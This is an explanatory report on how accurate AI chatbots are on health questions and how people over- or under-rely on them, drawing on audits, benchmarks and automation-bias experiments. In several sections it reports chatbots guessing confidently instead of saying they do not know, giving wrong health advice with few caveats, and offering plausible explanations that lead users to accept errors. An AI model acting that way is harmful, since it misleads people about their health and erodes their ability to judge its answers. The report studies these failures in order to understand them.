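Distrusting counterintuitive advice is sometimes prudent. Someone with chest pain who doubts the advice "it is probably acid reflux" may make an unnecessary trip to hospital, but that is much less harmful than a missed heart attack. However, both the intuitive and the counterintuitive advice were accurate, so the lower ratings for counterintuitive advice suggest underreliance. To show overreliance on intuitive advice, an experiment would need to include advice that is intuitive but wrong.

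This habit also distorts what users learn from experience. Users who judge answers by whether they fit their existing beliefs learn how often the chatbot agrees with them. They would judge a chatbot that repeated all of their misconceptions to be completely accurate.

### How accurate chatbots are now

Two widely reported studies suggest that chatbots get a large share of health questions wrong, but both tested models that are now old. The more alarming is an audit that Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published in *BMJ Open*. In February 2025, they put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI, Grok and DeepSeek). Two experts rated 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that they rated highly problematic, according to HealthDay (2026).

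The audit counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledged that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The audit is good evidence that the chatbots of early 2025 could fail badly when questions pushed them towards bad advice, but it does not show that they got half of ordinary health questions wrong.

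The chatbots also gave users few signs of trouble. They answered confidently, with few caveats, and refused only two of the 250 questions.

The other study used questions closer to everyday ones and found fewer errors. Penn State's *Calling Doctor GPT* describes a competition in which 34 staff and students submitted 212 health prompts with the answers they had received from their choice of ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama3-8b. Nine physicians judged 76.2% of the answers accurate. The organisers offered prizes for the most accurate answers and one for the answer most likely to cause harm, so some entrants may have looked for failures.

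In both studies, accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Chatbots in the *BMJ Open* audit did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Those in the Penn State competition did well on obstetrics and on ear, nose and throat problems, but poorly on neurology, dermatology and internal medicine. A user who has received correct answers about a pregnancy therefore has little evidence of how accurate the chatbot will be about a rash.

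Chatbots' answers to health questions have improved considerably. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant, released that May, with physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but could not use AI. A separate panel of physicians rated the model's answers higher on criteria including accuracy and completeness. The model also missed fewer warning signs and more often asked for context it needed.

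OpenAI also monitors health conversations for possible factual errors, and reported that the share of answers with at least one had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not state the share itself, which could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%. Those rates would call for quite different levels of caution. Such rapid change also makes users' past experience outdated. Somebody who found several errors in a chatbot's answers in 2024 may now trust it too little, because the model behind the same name has changed.

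OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports a score of 58.3 out of 100 on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations. HealthBench awards points against criteria that physicians wrote. An answer can lose points by leaving out something useful, so the score does not mean that 42% of the model's answers were wrong. Longer answers have more chances to earn points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the version of HealthBench designed for clinicians, GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

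OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, and it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. These conversations were unusually difficult, so the error rates do not apply to ordinary use. Each also involved an error that someone had noticed, and a chatbot could make fewer such errors while still making ones that users rarely catch.

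Independent tests of recent chatbots tend to cover narrow subjects and assess more than accuracy. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* (Ying, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which chatbots, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, answered common questions about a wrist injury. As the title indicates, the answers were not transparent or readable enough. A patient may be unable to understand an accurate answer or see where it came from.

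### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A chatbot that does not have the right answer can say so or guess. Users who read "I don't know" learn that the chatbot lacks the answer, but they cannot tell a confident guess from a right answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge across many fields, measures how often models guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

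Leading models differ greatly on this measure. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

These rates cover only the questions a chatbot fails to answer correctly, so they are not overall error rates. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 70 out of 100 hard questions correctly. If the first guesses wrongly on half of the remaining 30, its user receives 15 wrong answers. If the second guesses wrongly on 4% of them, its user receives about one wrong answer and 29 replies that it does not know. Someone who asked only questions that both answer correctly would see no difference between them.

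A chatbot that answers more questions correctly does not necessarily guess less. On Artificial Analysis' test, Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right (68%), but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest overall score, which covers hallucination as well as recall. The test is not specific to health, and its questions are harder than most that patients ask, so chatbots should guess less often in everyday use. They are most likely to guess on unusual questions, where a user's good experience with common ones is least relevant.

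### When users notice an error

In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) measured how noticing an error affects trust. They asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about how much fish oil to take. Participants rated their trust at the start, after reading advice that conflicted with what they already knew, and after the AI doctor had tried to make amends. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss.

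The AI doctor varied in three ways. It blamed either its own inaccurate information or the user for saying too little. It offered either sympathy or detailed advice with links. It appeared either as a human-like figure or as an ordinary chat window. Taking the blame, showing sympathy and looking human each raised trust slightly, by 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Trust recovered most, to 4.38, in the group that saw a human-like doctor who blamed the user and offered sympathy. It was lowest, at 3.36, when messages in an ordinary chat window blamed the user and gave detailed advice. Each group had only about 64 people, so the ranking may be partly due to chance. But a human-like figure and a kind phrase are no evidence that the next answer will be right, whereas users could at least check the detailed advice.

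Every participant saw some attempt to repair trust, so the experiment cannot show how much trust would have returned without one. It also used a single imagined conversation. People who have received good answers from a chatbot for a long time might react less strongly to one mistake.

So steep a fall in trust may not be an overreaction. After 20 confirmed right answers, a single error should not change a user's opinion very much, because it raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate only from about 14% to about 21%. But the participants had no such record, and the first answer they saw was bad. Even a user with a long record should consider how many errors they have missed. If they notice only one error in five, as in the example of 200 answers, the chatbot has made about five errors for each one they notice.

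A chatbot may lose less trust if it corrects its own error than if another source does. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made small talk and then stated a common health misconception, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

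| Who corrected the error | Fall in belief, on a 7-point scale | Drew's trustworthiness, out of 7 | Drew's expertise, out of 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The corrections reduced belief in the false claim by similar amounts, but participants trusted Drew more when Drew had made the correction. Some saw the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the other groups, a few people came to resent Drew's earlier friendliness, and one said Drew had seemed credible "probably because he was so pleasant".

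Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their experiment shows only that self-correction did less damage than the alternatives, because they did not measure trust before the correction or include a group that saw no error. Trust in Drew may still have fallen in all three groups.

They also found that people who had told Drew more about themselves changed their beliefs more after Drew's own correction, but not after a correction from Dr. Kerry or the web page. A chatbot's friendliness, which may make its false claims more persuasive, could therefore also help it correct the beliefs they cause, if it detects the error.

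Real chatbots cannot be relied on to correct their own mistakes. Drew corrected its mistake because the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction. One participant said that knowing Drew could correct misinformation made them trust its statements more, which would be reasonable if Drew caught most of its errors. But if a chatbot makes 10 errors in 200 answers and corrects two, seeing those corrections gives the user more reason to believe the eight false answers that remain.

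## What studies of automation show about reliance on a usually correct aid

Long before chatbots, pilots and control-room operators used machines that were usually right, and psychologists studied what happened when those machines failed. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

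In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, "disuse" for neglect of it, and "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a job without considering how well people can do the part that remains. Lee and See later adopted the terms "misuse" and "disuse".

Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and argued that designers often forget how rare faults are. Suppose a detector checks a machine 10,000 times, a fault is present in 10 of those checks, and the detector wrongly sounds an alarm in 1% of the rest. It will produce about 100 false alarms, or ten for every real fault. An operator who learns to ignore the detector will usually be right, but will also ignore the alarms for real faults. A chatbot that told people to see a doctor about every symptom could lose its users' attention in the same way.

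### Steady reliability and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

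After about 20 minutes, participants whose aid had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose aid had variable reliability. The constant condition included a consistently poor aid, so the result suggests that people relax when an aid behaves predictably, not only when it is very good.

When participants only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. Since they could recognise a failure, they most likely missed some in the main experiment because they were attending to the steering and fuel.

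Automation complacency means checking an automated aid less than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, supports an attention account of it, concluding that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

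People are often right to pay less attention to an instrument that rarely needs it, so a missed failure alone does not prove that someone was complacent. Researchers also need to know how often the person checked the instrument and how often they should have.

The effect does not appear in every setting. In an earlier experiment with simulated air traffic control, researchers expected that when a computer aid missed a conflict, people using the aid would be less likely to spot it than people working without one. The results did not support this.

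### Missed events and wrong instructions

People make omission errors when they miss a problem because an aid didn't mention it, and commission errors when they follow an aid's wrong advice. Both can come from automation bias, which means using an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. *Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into a red zone.

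Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Event | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aid gave the right instruction (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
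| Aid said nothing (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Some of these figures follow from Skitka's averages by subtraction. For the six events that the aid did not announce, Skitka counted any response as correct because it showed that the student had noticed the event.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted each one. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

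Yet students with the aid did better overall. The published abstract emphasises that people without automation outperformed those with it, which is true only of the events where the aid failed. Over all 100 events, the aid led to about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If students had used it the same way whatever its accuracy, it would have stopped being useful only when it failed on about one event in five.

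On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Judged by these estimates, they could have trusted the aid too little and still relied on it when the gauges showed that it was wrong. Correcting people's beliefs about a chatbot's accuracy therefore might not be enough to change what they do with a particular answer.

Skitka distinguished two ways people might follow a wrong instruction. They might act without looking at the other evidence, or look at it and give it too little weight. Chatbot users could make either mistake. Most participants in the source-link experiments never opened a page, but in Kim and colleagues' experiment, many who opened one still gave the wrong answer.

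### People who have seen the aid fail

If complacency grows because failures are rare, showing people a failure during training might reduce it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. When something went wrong, an aid raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants experienced faults that did not set off the alarm, while others were only told that this could happen.

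Participants who had experienced missed alarms monitored the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they made just as many commission errors. They seem to have learned that the alarm could fail, but not to doubt the aid in general.

Another process-control experiment with 24 people measured complacency directly, by recording how much information participants looked up before accepting the aid's advice. Exposure to failures during training significantly reduced complacency. Participants who followed false advice tended to be highly complacent, but complacency did not always lead to an error, presumably because some people who check too little avoid errors by chance.

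*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. These findings are compatible, because training may make an error less common without preventing it entirely. Bahner and colleagues' result is also discouraging for chatbot users, because someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a reference may check references from then on but still accept a wrong drug dose.

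### Doctors given wrong advice

Medicine is a closer comparison because the aid judges a person's health. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. In another study the article cites, false alerts from prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall.

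Dratsch and colleagues' 2023 experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays) measured the effect more precisely. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

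| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. They also did slightly better than the others when the suggestion was right, so their advantage was not just greater suspicion of AI. The gap between the columns probably exaggerates the harm, because right suggestions may have improved the figures in the first column.

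The run of 10 correct suggestions made the system look better than it was. A system with the 30% error rate that followed would get 10 in a row right less than 3% of the time. The radiologists therefore had some reason to trust it, although 10 correct results are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered the weaknesses of language models and how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

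Doctors who received error-free suggestions chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases where they appeared, the difference in those cases would have been about 37 points.

Looking at the suggestions was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants did so. The course may have helped, though the trial could not test this without an untrained group, but it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from flawed suggestions. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether doctors given flawed suggestions did worse than they would have done alone.

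*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. Correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, though this figure probably refers to odds. Both effects may occur because people follow the advice.

People sometimes keep relying on an AI despite evidence that it is wrong. Digital Health Insights describes experiments published in July 2026 in which medical professionals judged how well a treatment worked for a fictitious disease. An AI had wrongly classified patients as more or less sensitive to the treatment, and the professionals tended to trust its classification even when the results contradicted it.

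### Doctors who ignore good advice

Doctors also underuse AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group with conventional resources, so the physicians who had it gained little of the benefit it might have offered.

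The model's task was easier than that of a doctor in a clinic, because the written cases already contained the relevant facts. But the physicians worked from the same cases, so this does not explain why access to the model helped them so little.

Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. Members of the public have less medical expertise, so they may be less likely to override a chatbot's advice, though they can still reject an answer because it conflicts with what they already believe.

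### Habitual AI users and altered hospital instructions

In *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of these ideas with ordinary readers of health information. They studied learned dependency, which they define as habitual reliance on AI that develops through repeated use, often at the expense of independent thinking. They expected people with more learned dependency to be worse at telling accurate AI text from inaccurate.

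The first experiment had 338 participants, nearly all of them business students. Each read a hospital's discharge instructions for a patient next to a version written by GPT-4o. The AI version was either accurate or had wrong medical details in three places, and some participants saw key passages in bold. Participants then rated how much they trusted the AI version. They had already answered questions about how much they depended on AI in general.

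Participants trusted accurate versions more than inaccurate ones, but the difference shrank by 0.4 points for each extra point on the five-point scale of dependency on AI. The published coefficient for accuracy is 2.1 points, but its confidence interval is so wide that the figure probably applies to someone with a dependency score of zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. If so, the difference in trust would be about 0.9 points for a participant with a dependency score of 3 and close to zero for one with a score of 5.

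Ahmed and colleagues repeated the experiment with 563 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and put errors in six places instead of three. Participants with average dependency trusted the accurate version only 0.2 points more than the inaccurate one. The model predicts a difference of 0.66 points for people one point below average on dependency, and slightly more trust in the inaccurate version for people one point above average. That reversal may only result from fitting a straight line, but it suggests that the more dependent participants barely distinguished the two versions.

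The pattern fits automation bias, but the evidence that dependency causes it is weak. Ahmed and colleagues randomly assigned the accuracy of the text and the bold type, but they could only measure dependency. People who find medical text difficult might use AI more and also miss more errors. In the first experiment, the answers about trust and dependency were so closely related that the questionnaires may not have measured separate things. In the second, two of the four trust questions were about AI tools in general, and a few errors in one text might not change people's opinion of those tools.

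Careless answers could also produce much of this pattern. Someone who agreed with most statements without reading the texts closely would appear dependent, trusting and insensitive to errors. Ahmed and colleagues found that only about 1% of participants gave the same answer to every question, but this check would miss people who tended to agree but didn't always do so. The online participants received 50 cents for a task that took the students about 10 minutes, so some may have rushed.

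Bold type did not detectably change average trust in either experiment, even though it marked all six errors in the second. It also did not significantly change how dependency affected people's sensitivity to errors. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that highlighting is not enough to improve people's judgement. But their published regressions do not test whether bold type widened the overall gap between trust in accurate and inaccurate text. If it raised trust in accurate text and lowered trust in inaccurate text by the same amount, average trust would not change. So the result is better evidence that highlighting leaves average trust unchanged than that it fails to help people notice errors.

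### Fewer errors, each less likely to be caught

If people check less as an aid improves, they will catch a smaller share of its errors. They will not necessarily accept more errors in total, because the aid also makes fewer. In the following invented example, a chatbot improves and its users become much less watchful.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers per 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Share of errors that users catch | 60% | 20% |
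| Chance that a given error gets past the user | 40% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted per 100 | 8 | 1.6 |

Users now accept only a fifth as many errors, even though the share of errors they accept has doubled from 40% to 80%. An experiment that measured only this share, the overreliance rate, could make users seem worse off. When the rate doubles, users still benefit as long as the improvement cuts errors by more than half. Even users who stopped catching errors altogether would accept only two wrong answers in every 100.

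This is reassuring only if the remaining errors are no worse than the old ones. If the average accepted error became five times as harmful, total harm would be as great as before. That could happen if developers fixed mostly minor mistakes, or if a good record encouraged people to ask about drug doses as well as diets, since one serious dosing error could do more harm than many poor suggestions about vitamins.

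Total harm could also stay the same if people asked five times as many questions. At the scale of current use, even a very low rate means many accepted wrong answers. If 300 million people each asked one health question a week and accepted one wrong answer per 1,000 questions, they would accept 300,000 wrong answers a week.

The calculation also leaves out whether errors are shared. If a million people ask different doctors about a drug, they may get different wrong answers, and a friend or pharmacist may correct some of them. If a chatbot gives all of them the same wrong answer and 80% accept it, 800,000 people will hold the same false belief. They may confirm it for each other, and asking the same chatbot again will not help. Shared errors are especially dangerous when harm increases faster than the number of people affected. A few parents who wrongly refuse a vaccine put their own children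 at risk, but if many in one town refuse it, an outbreak could follow.

### From operators to chatbot users

People who ask a chatbot about their health differ from the participants in the automation experiments in ways that could make them more or less prone to inappropriate reliance.

| | Operators in the simulations | People asking about their health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Practised the task and learned how the aid worked | Usually have none |
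| Contact with the aid | Continuous, for minutes or hours | Occasional |
| Independent evidence | Accurate instruments on the same screen | Often none unless they look for it |
| Time to respond | Often seconds | Often hours or days |
| What they risk | A poor score | Their own health |

The attention explanation applies least directly to chatbots, because someone reading an answer about a rash usually isn't doing another demanding task at the same time. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with only one task detected automation failures very well. But those people knew what a failure looked like, while a chatbot user can read an answer carefully and still not recognise a wrong dose.

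This also changes what counts as harm from the aid. Skitka's students noticed almost every event without the aid, so the events they missed with it were a clear loss. People with a worrying symptom may have had little chance of working out the cause alone. To judge whether a chatbot harmed them, a researcher would need to know what they would otherwise have believed or done. They might have followed a bad web page or a relative's mistaken advice.

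Omission errors are probably even harder for chatbot users to notice than for operators. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge still moved into the red zone when the aid gave no warning, but if a chatbot fails to mention that two medicines interact, nothing on the screen shows the omission. The physicians who asked ChatGPT about replacing chloride noticed that its reply lacked a health warning because they already knew that bromide was poisonous.

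The findings on wrong instructions seem more likely to carry over to chatbots, because doctors and other professionals also followed bad advice when they could compare it with a written case or an image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Most chatbot users have less medical training than these professionals and find answers harder to check, so they may well follow wrong advice more often.

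Most users also see the chatbot's answer before they have an opinion of their own. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. A radiologist can decide what an image shows before looking at an AI's suggestion, but someone who asks a chatbot what a blood test measures can do little to work out an answer beforehand.

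Chatbot users have more time than operators, and more at stake. In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds whether or not the student had responded. A person considering a new supplement can usually wait a day and ask a pharmacist first. Many people also later see a doctor, who may catch an error they missed.

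## Whether trust in a chatbot makes false health claims harder to spot

A doctor or pharmacist may correct a chatbot's single wrong answer, but a broader worry is that chatbots make users worse at recognising false health information. This worry combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What a study has to compare |
| --- | --- |
| Users believe the particular falsehoods a chatbot tells them | The same false statement from a chatbot and from another source, or belief before and after hearing it |
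| Using a chatbot makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones | People with and without a chatbot, judging a mixture of true and false claims |
| Chatbot users gradually lose the ability to judge claims unaided | People who have and have not used a chatbot for weeks or months, all judging new claims without one |

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A chatbot that is right 19 times out of 20 may pass on a few falsehoods and still improve its users' judgement overall. Its users may judge health claims well while using it but learn nothing from it, much as a driver can follow a navigation app for years without learning the route.

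### The same text as an article, a chat or a forum post

In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026) tested whether a falsehood is more believable when it comes from a chatbot. They showed 405 people four short health texts in Polish. Each person saw all four in the same format, either as online news articles, conversations with ChatGPT or forum posts.

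A fact-checking service had judged two of the claims true: that vitamin C does not prevent infections, and that soaking the feet in warm water can help reduce a fever. It had judged the other two false, one promoting urine therapy and the other the claim that 80% of people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated each text's credibility from 1 to 5.

| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
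| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

Participants rated true texts higher than false ones in every format, but the gap was about half as large for ChatGPT conversations as for articles. The format had no detectable effect on ratings of the true texts, so the ChatGPT version did not make people more willing to believe everything. Participants doubted its false texts less firmly than those in articles, but on average they still did not believe them, giving ratings below 3, the middle of the scale.

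Trust in AI probably does not explain the result, because false claims seemed even more credible in forum posts than in the chatbot format. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that a conversational format makes people less vigilant. But the formats also differed in other ways, since the forum version showed a username that hinted at health expertise and the article version had a photograph and sharing buttons. No group read the texts as plain text, so the article format may also have made people more suspicious of the false claims, perhaps because a news story promoting urine therapy can look like clickbait.

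The study used only two false texts, so a peculiarity of either could have influenced the result. The participants were mostly women and mostly students, and they looked at screenshots of answers to questions they had not asked. Still, the result fits Liao and Sundar's finding that a conversational style made planted falsehoods more credible.

### A verdict without reasons

An older experiment shows that a chatbot can influence people while saying very little. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people in the United States to rate ten health statements from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct). Participants then saw advice from a simulated AI fact-checker, which was wrong for half of the statements, and rated each statement again.

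One group saw only a one-sentence verdict that the statement was likely true or likely false. A second group also saw a poor explanation, such as one that was vague or discussed cats when the statement was about humans. The third saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT 3.5. The table averages the published figures for the ten statements.

| Advice | Moved towards the AI's verdict | Changed sides, or took one after having no opinion |
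| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | 58% | 24% |
| Verdict and poor explanation | 60% | 25% |
| Verdict and plausible explanation | 69% | 35% |

A verdict without an explanation moved more than half of the ratings towards it, and a verdict with a poor explanation moved at least as many. But most people whose ratings moved did not change sides. The difference between moving towards a verdict and accepting it was clearest for the five statements with wrong advice. Before the advice, the majority was right about three of them. It was still right about all three after a wrong verdict alone, but wrong about all three after a plausible wrong explanation.

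The effect may be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants knew they were testing a tool for checking health misinformation, which gave them a reason to take its verdicts seriously, and they lost nothing by being wrong. Sergeeva and colleagues also had no group that rated the statements twice without advice, so some of the change in ratings might have happened anyway.

Participants' stated trust in the system was a poor predictor of how much they changed their beliefs. The correlation was at most 0.48 for any statement in the group that saw only verdicts, and at most 0.36 in the group that saw plausible explanations. The researchers suggest that people rely on the system's reputation when they have nothing else to judge, but weigh a plausible explanation on its own merits. If so, someone who distrusts chatbots can still believe a false answer because its explanation is plausible.

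### Better on average, worse when the chatbot is wrong

Whether chatbots make people worse at telling true from false depends on how often the chatbot is right. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge claims about general knowledge, such as how many moons Neptune has. The claims were written to fool readers, and half were true. Some participants had no help, some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and some read a short explanation by ChatGPT, which gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

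| Help | Correct overall | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

The explanations raised accuracy by 15 points overall, but participants who read a wrong explanation did worse than people with no help. They spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed the errors. Many said that an explanation looked convincing or that they knew too little about the subject to disagree.

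The passages were almost as useful as the explanations and much less misleading, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. Which kind of help is better depends on the chatbot's accuracy. If people behaved as they did in this experiment, explanations would beat passages whenever the chatbot was right more than about 70% of the time:

8 × share right > 19 × share wrong

People who read ChatGPT's explanations judged claims more accurately than people who read passages, by 8 percentage points, when ChatGPT was right, but less accurately, by 19 points, when it was wrong. With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, people would judge about 84% of claims correctly using explanations, 78% using passages and 60% alone. Those using explanations would still accept most of the chatbot's errors.

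These projections are rough because each group had only 16 people and ChatGPT may have failed on unusually difficult claims. The claims also weren't about health. But the students in Skitka's study showed the same pattern with their flight aid.

### Fact-checks that did not improve judgement

A chatbot can also fail to help when its answers are often uncertain. For *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 US adults 40 political headlines, half of them true. Participants said either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it, and some also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5.

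One experiment measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower when people saw ChatGPT's fact-checks, but the 95% confidence interval for the change was −10.0 to 0.9 points, so the experiment did not establish that discernment fell. Fact-checks written by humans raised discernment by 18 points.

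ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines and poor at recognising true ones.

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines (20) | False headlines (20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The chatbot's fact-checks did harm in two cases. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it labeled unsure rose by 9.1 points. Average discernment fell by 4.5 points, and these six headlines account for about 3.5 of them. Participants seem to have taken "unsure" as a sign that a dubious story might be true. This is a problem for health chatbots because developers often want them to express uncertainty.

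People also made little use of ChatGPT where it performed best. It correctly identified 18 headlines as false, but DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in them. This underreliance partly explains the lack of an overall benefit.

The comparison with human fact-checks is less informative than it looks. The human fact-checks gave a clear and correct verdict on all 40 headlines, along with information on whether the publisher was reliable. ChatGPT gave a correct verdict on only 21. An AI with the same accuracy and clear wording might have done as well. The researchers also collected the human fact-check data about a year after the rest.

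Some participants could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who chose to see the fact-check of a headline that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than those who did not. They may have looked because they already found the headline believable and then ignored the answer, so the difference does not show that the fact-check persuaded them.

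The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date and had no web search to help it assess news it may never have encountered. A current chatbot that searches the web would probably give fewer wrong or unsure verdicts, so the experiment is poor evidence of how chatbots affect discernment now. It is better evidence that accurate verdicts do not help people who disregard them.

### Four weeks with an AI fact-checker

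Testing whether people gradually lose the ability to judge information unaided requires a longer study. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, in week 2 and in week 4. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, judged them again, and judged new items without help.

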